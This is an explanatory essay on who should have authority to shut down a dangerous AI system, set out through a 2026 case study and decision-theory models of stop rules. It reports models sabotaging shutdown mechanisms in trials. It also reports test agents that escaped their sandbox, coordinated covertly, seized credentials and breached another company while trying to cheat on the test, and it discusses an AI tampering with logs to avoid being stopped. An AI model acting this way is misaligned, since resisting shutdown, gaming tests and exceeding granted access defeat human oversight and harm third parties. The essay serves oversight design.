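# Who should decide to shut down a dangerous AI system: executives, operators or expert reviewers

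## What it means to shut down an AI system, and who could give the order

Shutting down an AI system means halting some or all of its activity. People use the phrase for acts as different as pausing one program for a minute and permanently destroying a model. Any such act is called a stop, and a deactivation is a stop of the whole system that lasts until someone decides to restart it. Lawmakers and journalists mostly talk of a "kill switch", which *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way for an organisation to quickly shut down the processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants have long had such equipment, but for AI it is still "more of an aspiration than a reality", as Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American,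 September 2026).

In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) distinguishes an AI model, which only produces output, from the program that acts on that output. An agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little supervision) can send an email only because a program with access to the email account carries out the model's request. Whoever controls that program can therefore halt the agent, whatever the model writes. Telling the model to stop is much less reliable. Perez reports trials by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those set-ups were contrived, but in a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of misbehaviour linked to resisting shutdown was about 16 percent, which is still far too high to rely on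 the model's cooperation.

Who gives the order became a pressing question in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the AI developer Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) reports that by September several heads of AI companies wanted slower development, and that California's governor had told a panel of experts to study a kill-switch requirement, nearly two years after vetoing one. In October, Kevin Frazier wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it was still unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

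### From one agent to the whole model

The narrowest stop is to pause one agent. An operator, the person who runs or watches the system day to day, can usually do this from a console within seconds and resume the agent just as quickly. Automatic equipment may be faster. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) relays a statement by the chipmaker NVIDIA that its monitoring hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted area. But a pause does not affect what the agent has already set in motion. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment agent that has sent its instruction to another system. Halting the agent may not cancel the payment, and someone then has to find out whether the money has gone. The agent may also have handed parts of its work to sub-agents, which can keep running until someone stops them too.

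Revoking the agent's credentials reaches further. These are the passwords and digital keys that let its program use an email account, a database or a payment service. An administrator at the company that uses the agent, or at the service it connects to, can cancel them, and the agent loses access the next time the service checks them. Cancelling one credential also cancels every credential derived from it, as *Law at the Speed of AI* points out, so one cancellation can cut off a whole chain of sub-agents. An administrator can normally reverse this by issuing new keys, but in NVIDIA's OpenShell software, deleting the sandbox (the sealed environment in which an agent runs) leaves a frozen agent unable to resume.

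Halting a training run is up to the developer, whose research and infrastructure staff control the computers on which the model learns and can stop the job at once. Training software usually saves copies of the model along the way, so staff can resume the work later and lose little except time, though that can be a lot of time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI published the account on 18 August. After the July break-in, OpenAI had also paused research jobs in which a model could run code or use tools with internet access, and its staff then reviewed them one by one to decide which could safely restart.

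Withdrawing a model from users only requires the company that serves it to refuse their requests. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its public model down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites, but restoring access was slow. Access came back in stages and was complete only on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that the government had pointed to. A withdrawal also does not affect copies on other people's machines. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cut-off is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but a global one is almost impossible.

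Another way to shut down a model is to delete its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever controls the storage can do this in minutes, and nobody can undo it if no copy survives, but that is hard to verify. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to destroy face-recognition models that it had built from its users' pictures without proper consent. The order relied on the company's own sworn statement because, as Perez notes, an outsider cannot readily confirm that a model is gone. In an emergency, deletion also offers little that withdrawal does not, and it destroys evidence of what went wrong.

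### The candidates for the decision

Operators are the obvious candidates to give the order because they work directly with the system. The senior authority above them is an executive, board or board committee that answers for the whole organisation. Expert reviewers are chosen for their technical knowledge and kept outside the chain of command that profits from the system running. An organisation can also leave the decision to an automatic rule written in advance, which software carries out when an agreed signal appears. The trigger is that signal, or any other evidence that people have agreed will justify a stop.

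In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. Control acts before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens at the level of policy and management, or after the event, and aims to detect failures, repair them or change incentives. Operators and automatic rules exercise control, while boards and review panels mostly do oversight by reading reports. A board or panel with the power to stop a running system would therefore have to exercise control too, which would require live information and enough understanding of the system to interpret it. An automatic rule needs no one's attention at the critical moment, but someone must have spelled out beforehand what the system must not do. Manheim and Homewood think such limits are impossible to design where the context keeps changing or nothing constrains what the system can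 do.

Organisations can share the shutdown decision among several parties. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in August, monitoring software raises the alarm and pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Capability, authority and duty

Stop capability is the technical means to stop a system. Stop authority is the recognised right to order a stop without asking anyone else first. A duty to stop is an obligation to act when the trigger occurs, and a person who fails to act has to answer for it.

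An engineer's administrator account might let her end any process on the company's servers, including a misbehaving agent that belongs to another team. But if nobody has told her that she may shut down that team's work, and nobody will blame her for leaving it running, she will most likely send a message and wait.

Someone may also see the danger but have none of the three. Perez imagines an agent that lets an internet-connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. Authority is also of little use if the system cannot verify who holds it. In a case that Perez takes from a study of deployed agents, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and on his instructions an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights.

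The ability to stop an AI agent and the authority to do so tend to belong to different parties, and Perez also worries that the party that profits from the system may have no incentive to interrupt it. He looked for the consequences in 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that in 972 of them nothing stopped the system while it was doing the harm. In 340 of those cases, someone had a stop available but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but missing; 506 lacked the authority and 126 lacked the technology. For agentic systems, by contrast, the missing element was usually the technology, in 30 of 35 cases.

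The split between authority and technology is less certain than these numbers make it look. Two language models did the first coding, and they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of incidents. By convention, Perez also counted deepfakes and similar content as lacking authority, and his "authority" includes that of courts and regulators as well as anyone inside a company. His count of the 241 stops that did happen is more reliable, since the two models agreed on those questions about 80 percent of the time. The largest group, 76 stops, were private organisations' own decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product, and the smallest, 32, were technical cut-offs inside the system.

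### Four questions, and four things to stop

Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine: what can be stopped and at what risk, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. He compares the answers for an escalator, a chemical plant, a railway and AI agents that work across several companies' systems.

| | What a stop can do | Who may stop it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
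|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Halt the machine at once, in general safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Anyone's |
| Chemical plant | Bring the process down in stages | Qualified operators; also regulators and courts | Thresholds set in advance | Certified experts and officials |
| Railway | Halt one train, with effects on the rest of the line | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and act | Signals that rule books define for each role | Passengers' and professionals' |
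| AI agents | Halt one part while others may run on | Developer, deploying company and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Largely the company's own judgement, on evidence that the system itself can corrupt | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

The plant needs trained staff because its running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power abruptly may release them, which is the accident the shutdown was supposed to prevent.

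Stopping a train safely takes coordination. If a passenger on a current train pulls the alarm at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations the train keeps going, and the driver decides whether to halt there or continue to a platform where people can get off safely. This rule is sensible, but it went badly at Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013. Smoke filled a carriage, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that it had reached anyone. An organisation that lets junior staff report a danger but not stop it runs a similar risk if their reports go unanswered.

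AI agents combine these difficulties, since a shutdown may have to be safe, properly sequenced and coordinated, and the agent may act to get round it. Perez concludes that no single party can halt such a system entirely. That seems too pessimistic when a developer trains or tests its own model on its own machines, because one organisation controls nearly everything needed to stop it and who decides is largely an internal matter. The conclusion fits much better once agents are acting on other companies' systems.

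### Missed stops and needless stops

Two kinds of error can occur, even with the escalator. A missed stop is a failure to stop a system that was in fact dangerous, and a needless stop is stopping one that was in fact safe.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video that shows riders passing McCluskey for more than twenty minutes. Any of them could have pressed the marked stop button, and was allowed to, but none did. A transit employee stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. The opposite risk is misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall, but it put up prominent signs after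 an escalator strangled a rider. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

People who have built their work around an AI model are the most exposed to needless shutdowns. If the model suddenly disappears, their workflows "could be disrupted overnight", Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

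How much evidence should be enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a missed stop does harm M, a needless stop does harm N, and the probability that the system is dangerous is p. Letting the system run then has an expected harm of pM, and stopping it has an expected harm of (1 − p)N, so stopping is better once p is greater than N/(M + N). If a missed stop would be 99 times as harmful as a needless one, the threshold is 1 percent. In practice nobody knows p or M precisely for an AI system, and the people who might decide do not all feel the two harms equally.

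The choice of decision-maker therefore trades needless shutdowns against missed ones. If anyone on shift may stop the system, fewer dangerous systems will keep running, but more safe ones will be shut down. Requiring an executive's approval should reduce needless shutdowns and increase missed ones, partly because approval takes time and partly because a shutdown immediately costs the company money. Vermeer told Hall that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial. Expert reviewers might reduce both mistakes, since they are better placed to tell a real danger from a false alarm. But the system keeps running during the hours they spend reviewing the evidence, unless someone else has already paused it.

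## How OpenAI's agents were noticed and stopped in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, which stores AI models and datasets for other developers, is an unusually good case for studying who stops a dangerous system, because OpenAI has published a timeline of events, often precise to the minute. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment, but agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had improvised inside one of OpenAI's services, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

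Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report is the main source for what its staff saw and did, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents' behaviour. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, questioned nine of its researchers and used AI to review about 1,300 agent transcripts, most of them extremely long.

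OpenAI limited METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could redact anything that was not already public. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it writes that all important redactions were marked. The bigger limitation is that the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how the company had investigated and responded, so OpenAI's own account is the only source on who at the company made which decisions.

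A stop can come late because people lack the authority or the technology to shut the system down, a distinction Perez draws. They may also lack evidence that anything is wrong, or those who have the evidence may fail to escalate it to someone who can act. The table gives the main dates in Universal Time.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No stop that OpenAI mentions |
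| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff had traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents | Advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | Took the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI had repaired the service | Approved a restart of the tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face knew it had an intruder, but not whose | Cut off the intruder's access |
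| 17 July | OpenAI knew of the attack, but not that its own agents were behind it | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were safe |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 led OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym agents | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence | Blocked ExploitGym completely |

### Two warnings before July

Around 26 May an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom the team told or whether it could have halted the run. The UN General Assembly's scientific panel on AI looked at the episode in a brief of 21 September. According to the summary in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit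 in July.

Missing evidence was partly the problem in May. Cheating is common when developers train models by trial and reward, and a team that halted a run at every instance would get little training done. One agent on a forbidden website may not have looked like the start of a larger problem. But the team could know that an agent had crossed a boundary without understanding the wider significance, and this alone was worth reporting to the people who guarded that boundary. OpenAI does not say whether the team reported it, so a failure to escalate is at least as plausible as a lack of evidence.

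The response to the 27 June warning is harder to excuse. A security monitoring tool detected an agent scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders investigated and found that the activity came from an ExploitGym run, and that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

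These were clearly operators, and they had some of the evidence in front of them, but not all of it. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before, and responders discovered this only on 5 July. Nothing suggests that the operators lacked the technical means, since responders did stop ExploitGym runs three weeks later. It is less clear whether they had the authority. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else made the final decision, but OpenAI doesn't say who, and the word may just be a loose way of saying that the on-call staff decided.

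The most likely explanation is that staff misjudged what they saw. ExploitGym tasks involve attacking software, so staff may have assumed that an agent attacking something was doing its assigned work. They also seem to have had no agreed trigger for escalation. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation. Its examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which were visible on 27 June.

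A needless stop would also have done little harm, because it would only have interrupted a test that OpenAI could run again. The rule that weighs the harm of each mistake would therefore have justified stopping for even a small chance of real danger. The staff could hardly have estimated that chance at the time, but they did not need a precise estimate to decide.

### A stop that lasted two days

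Late on 4 July the agents used the internal service so heavily that it crashed. Responders opened a security incident the next day, found that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI told METR that it paused some evaluations while it investigated. Once people recognised the security breach, they evidently had the authority and the technical means to contain it, and did so within hours.

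But they treated it as a breach of one service. They closed the hole that the agents had used and removed the shared credential, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. They did not deal with the agents' habit of working together, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Of the delays in the case, this is the clearest example of a failure to escalate, because people inside the company knew about the board but the information had not reached those who needed it.

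After the stop, someone had to decide whether to start again. Restart authority is the recognised right to end a stop and let the system run again. If the wrong people hold it, they can cause as much damage as a good decision to stop would prevent. According to METR, OpenAI approved restarting experiments on 7 July. Neither report identifies who approved it or what that person had read.

The first run that METR studied began at about 21:00 that evening. By 00:06 agents were back on the internet, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board. A better-informed leader might still have approved the restart, but would have had reason to ask whether the repairs dealt with the agents as well as the service. The research model behind most of the attack had been in training while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI later found that unauthorised information sharing between agents had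 become more serious during one of its training runs, a problem that rebuilding a server does not address.

### Hugging Face ends the intrusion from its side

OpenAI's agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and less than twelve hours later they were running commands there. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack, but Hugging Face did, and it locked the agents out on Monday 13 July. It also had Modal, a cloud company, cut them off from a customer's machine that they had been using as a base.

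Hugging Face did not need to know who was behind the attack to do this. Its staff could see the damage on their own systems, and nobody disputes a company's right to block access to its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. The dates suggest that the delay of about two days came from finding and understanding the intruder, but confirming that would require Hugging Face's own account.

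Stopping the agents also depended partly on luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, because the agents had not expected to run out of budget together, but it does not know which process. OpenAI's timeline does not mention the event. The largest single reduction in the attack may therefore have been a deliberate stop by someone at OpenAI, a routine clean-up or a computer fault. But the remaining agents were still copying Hugging Face's private source code in the early hours of 13 July.

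Hugging Face also could not stop the agents, which kept running on OpenAI's computers. According to METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, one agent that lost access assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Blocking access protected Hugging Face but left the decision about the agents to OpenAI, which did not yet know there was a decision to make.

### From the first report to the last copy

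Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement but still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about whether its own data were safe.

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact, and between them they probably had enough evidence to work out what had happened. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server, though OpenAI does not say when, or whether anyone could have recognised the name. OpenAI had records, less than two weeks old, of a hijacked internal service. Neither company had reason to show its files to the other, and three more days passed.

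OpenAI finally noticed the problem when its agents attacked its own systems, not through anything to do with Hugging Face. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the internal service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the company's credential store, took control of an underlying machine and gave themselves a new administrator account. They also solved one of the test's tasks at 17:34.

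That delay was partly due to missing evidence, because the alert showed odd account activity and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. Responders may also have lacked a way to halt every test of a risky type with one command, which would have spared them from having to know which run was to blame. OpenAI writes that it is now developing such tooling. If its later 30-minute rule had applied to this alert, a pause would have been due at about 12:33, two hours before the secrets were stolen, according to the timeline.

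On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs and made the incident public on 21 July.

Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more copy that it had missed. OpenAI clearly lacked the capability to stop this copy sooner, because it had not found it. The delay was probably not very dangerous, since OpenAI had by then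 cut most of the research environment's connections to the internet and the last copy was little used. A similar delay would matter much more with a model that was trying to stay hidden.

### Who could have given the order

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every AI company to say who can stop a system, as opposed to recommending that someone else stop it. OpenAI does not identify anyone who had the authority to stop its agents before 20 July. It mentions two bodies that readers might expect to have had it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees safety on behalf of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI writes that the investigation and repairs went through its established safety governance processes, but neither body appears in its timeline of the incident. Executives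 appear only after responders had identified the scope of the problem.

Among its reforms, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" for misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. These rights cover pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a return to service. A company has little reason to clarify rights that everyone already understands, so in June and July staff were probably unsure who could make at least some of these decisions.

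Even so, unclear authority probably explains less of the delay than it seems to. On 5 July and again on 19 July, responders acted within hours of recognising a breach, and OpenAI does not describe them as waiting for anyone's permission. They may have waited without the report mentioning it. Taken at face value, though, the timeline shows that people intervened when they thought they had a security incident, and that they did not think so on 27 June. OpenAI comes close to admitting this, writing that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that some of the early signals could, with hindsight, have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

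OpenAI's response relies heavily on better alarms. It claims that its current monitoring software, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. No outsider has confirmed this, because planned repairs were outside METR's remit. An earlier page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run. On 27 June, the agents carried on even though the alarm had worked and the investigation was largely right.

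### The Medicare portal

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and found a second case, in which almost all of the delay came after the agent had finished. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but apparently no patient records. Much of the detail comes from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day.

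| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency takes the portal offline |
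| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

For nearly eight weeks, neither OpenAI nor the agency could act because neither knew that anything had happened. By the time OpenAI found out, the agent's run was long over, so there was nothing left to halt. But the flaw that had let the agent into the agency's portal was still open to anyone else who found it, and only the agency could close the portal. The agency still didn't know about the flaw. OpenAI just had to tell them, but took at least another 29 days to do so.

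At the hearing, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Waiting had some merit, since a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time and can cause needless alarm, but the agency could have checked the flaw itself, as it did within days of reading the email. Kwon did not defend the delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our response here was not good enough." He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

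The email went to an address where the public can report security problems. Security staff found it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and began checking the flaw on the Monday. On the Tuesday they confirmed it, executives discussed whether to take the portal offline as a precaution, and the portal was down by six that evening. The documents, as Information Age describes them, do not show whether security staff could have taken it offline on the Friday without asking. They rated the incident as low in impact, so they may have seen no reason to hurry, but closing a statistics website for a weekend would have done very little harm.

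Kwon conceded that OpenAI had handled the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, which relays the Guardian's report of the hearing. Because OpenAI treated the breach as technical, the news went to a technical inbox. On-call staff had made a similar mistake in June, when they took an escaping agent for part of a security test. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

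## Comparing decision rules: any one person, a majority, or a chain of approval

OpenAI's on-call staff probably misjudged the warning of 27 June. Competent people sometimes make mistakes like this, and an organisation can reduce them by combining several people's judgements. It can let any one of them stop the system, require a majority to agree, or send each proposed stop up a chain of managers who must all approve it. The choice of rule affects the number of missed and needless stops even if everyone's judgement stays the same.

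The basic model comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), which studies organisations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. It calls an organisation a polyarchy if any one member can approve a project, and a hierarchy if every level must approve it. With the same people, a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy does. If nobody made mistakes, the two structures would reach the same decisions.

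In a shutdown decision, the project can be the order to stop, which is a good project if the system is dangerous and a bad one if it is safe. The project can also be running the system. If any one person may stop the system, it runs only as long as everyone consents.

### A worked example

Suppose, as a fictional example, that five people watch an AI system. If the system is dangerous, each person has a 60% chance of recognising this. If it is safe, each has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. Assume for now that their judgements are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely.

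If any one of the five may stop the system, a danger continues only if all of them miss it. The chance of that is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent, so they stop about 99 percent of dangers. But a safe system keeps running only if none of the five raises a false alarm, and the chance of that is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent. The other 9.6 percent of safe episodes end in a needless stop.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the model to committees, where a project needs the approval of at least k of n members. The chance of a stop is the sum of the chances that exactly k people raise the alarm, that exactly k + 1 do, and so on up to n. If a stop needs three of five people, and each has a 60 percent chance of raising the alarm when the danger is real, the chance of a stop is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or 68 percent. In a chain of three levels, all three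 must say yes, which has a probability of 0.6³, or 22 percent.

| Rule | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of stopping a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 60% | 2% |
| Any one of five | 99% | 9.6% |
| Two of five | 91% | 0.38% |
| Three of five | 68% | 0.008% |
| Three levels, all of which must approve | 22% | 0.0008% |

A chain of approval almost never stops a safe system, but it lets 78 percent of dangers continue, far more than one person deciding alone would. Requiring two of five people to agree stops fewer safe systems than one person would and also misses fewer dangers. When any one person can stop the system, adding people leads to more unnecessary stops. With twenty people watching, someone would stop 33 percent of safe episodes.

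### Weighing the two mistakes

The best rule depends on the probability of danger, p, the harm from failing to stop a dangerous episode, M, and the harm from stopping a safe one, N. If a rule stops a share D of dangerous episodes and a share F of safe ones, its expected harm is p(1 − D)M + (1 − p)FN.

Suppose p is 1 percent. Switching from three of five to any one of five reduces the expected loss from missed stops by 0.01 × (0.990 − 0.683) × M, or 0.00307M. It increases the expected loss from needless stops by 0.99 × (0.0961 − 0.0001) × N, or 0.0950N. The any-one rule is therefore better once M is more than about 31 times N. If danger were ten times rarer, M would have to be about 310 times N. An organisation that has little idea how often its system is dangerous should not rely heavily on the exact figure.

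The break-even of 31 compares only two rules, and for a wide range of harms two of five is better than either.

| Harm of a missed stop, compared with a needless one | Best rule in the example |
|---|---|
| About the same, up to 1.6 times | Three of five |
| 1.6 to 119 times | Two of five |
| 119 to about 8,700 times | Any one of five |
| More than about 8,700 times | Do not run the system, even if nobody raises an alarm |

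A three-level chain of approval is better than a majority vote of three out of five only if a needless stop is nearly 70 times as harmful as a missed one. This could be true of some irreversible measures, but it is very unlikely to be true of a pause.

The case of two people helps explain why two of five does so well. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) points out that the choice of rule matters only when the two disagree. Under any sensible rule, the system stops if both see danger and keeps running if neither does. In the example, two people disagree in 48 percent of dangerous episodes and 3.9 percent of safe ones. Since only 1 percent of episodes are dangerous, the chance of danger after a split vote is about 11 percent. Stopping on a split vote is right if a missed stop is more than about eight times as harmful as a needless one.

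A single alarm from a group of five is weak evidence. If the other four have looked and seen nothing wrong, the chance of danger is about 0.8 percent, slightly lower than before anyone looked. If two people raise an alarm and the other three see nothing wrong, the chance is 38 percent.

### The cost of waiting for approval

So far, we have assumed that a stop prevents all of the harm, however long it takes. If a danger instead does c units of harm per minute, and each of L approval levels takes t minutes, then every danger the organisation stops still does cLt units of harm before the stop, and the expected harm of the rule rises by pDcLt.

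If an unstopped danger does its harm evenly over two hours and each level of approval takes ten minutes, a three-level chain takes half an hour, and even a successful stop prevents only three quarters of the harm. Counting the real dangers it fails to stop, the chain prevents 16 percent of the harm. A majority vote by five people that takes ten minutes prevents 63 percent, and the break-even between three of five and an immediate stop by any one person falls from 31 to 26. If the harm took only half an hour, the break-even would be 18 and the chain would prevent none of the harm.

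Sah and Stiglitz add a similar loss from delay to their model and find that it is largest in a hierarchy and smallest in a committee, because committee members all judge at once. But they warn that committee members may need time to talk. If each of five people takes two minutes to explain what she has seen to the whole group, that takes ten minutes. If each person instead explains it to the other four one at a time, the conversations total forty minutes.

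Managers in a chain may also approve requests without examining them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who chooses how long to investigate a subordinate's proposal before acting on it. The more urgent the decision, the less she investigates and the more likely she is to rubber-stamp it. If the top two levels in the example approved everything, the chain would stop 60 percent of dangers and 2 percent of safe episodes, the same as one person acting alone, but half an hour later.

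### When judgements are not independent

Assuming independence probably overstates the performance of larger groups the most. Suppose all five people read the same monitor. In dangerous episodes it displays signs of trouble 75 percent of the time, and each person recognises them with probability 0.8. In safe episodes it displays misleading signs 4 percent of the time, and each person mistakes them for danger with probability 0.5. Each person is exactly as accurate as before, since 0.75 × 0.8 is 0.6 and 0.04 × 0.5 is 0.02, but the group does much worse than it would if the five judged independently.

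| Rule | Dangers stopped, independent | Dangers stopped, one monitor | Safe episodes stopped, independent | Safe episodes stopped, one monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99% | 75% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| Two of five | 91% | 74% | 0.38% | 3.3% |
| Three of five | 68% | 71% | 0.008% | 2.0% |
| Three levels | 22% | 38% | 0.0008% | 0.5% |

When everyone relies on the same monitor, no rule can stop more than 75 percent of dangers, because nobody can react to a danger that the monitor misses. A majority rule also loses its near-perfect protection against false alarms, because misleading signs fool several people at once. Adding a sixth person who reads the same monitor would make almost no difference, but adding a second monitor that fails for different reasons would raise the limit from 75 to 94 percent. Sharing a monitor also makes the rules perform more alike, so an organisation that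 does so should worry less about how many people must agree and more about where their evidence comes from.

An AI system may also tamper with the evidence. To prevent a stop, it would have to deceive all five people if any one of them could act, three if three of five had to agree, and only one if three levels all had to approve. Someone trying to cause a needless stop would have to deceive only one person under the any-one rule, but all three levels under the chain of approval. If everyone relies on a log that the system can edit, one act of tampering deceives the whole group under any rule. Evidence that the system cannot alter is therefore especially valuable.

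People may also watch less carefully because they expect others to do it. Aghion and Tirole analyse this free-riding among several superiors who share the benefit of monitoring one subordinate. Each has less reason to monitor, and under the simplest assumption about how much effort monitoring takes, the group ends up less well informed. The group can still gain from extra members if a little attention takes little effort and close attention takes a great deal. A majority rule depends much more on everyone paying attention than a rule that lets any one person order a shutdown. If free-riding halved each person's chance of recognising a danger to 0.3, a rule that lets any one of five people order a shutdown would still stop 83 percent of dangers, but a rule that requires three of the five would stop only 16 percent.

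Even the any-one rule fails if people see the danger but don't act on it, as happened with the escalator riders at Davis station. Someone would probably have stopped the escalator within minutes if each rider had acted independently and had even a modest chance of pressing the stop button.

The decision rule can change how people judge. Sah and Stiglitz find that people should demand stronger evidence when any one of them can act, because nobody will recheck the decision. In a chain, the lower level can pass on weaker cases. If the five people became stricter under the any-one rule, each recognising 50 percent of dangers but raising false alarms only 0.5 percent of the time, they would stop 97 percent of dangers and 2.5 percent of safe episodes. The break-even against the original three of five would fall from 31 to about 8.5. Telling staff how sure they need to be may therefore reduce needless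 stops as much as requiring a second signature.

### The unilateralist's curse

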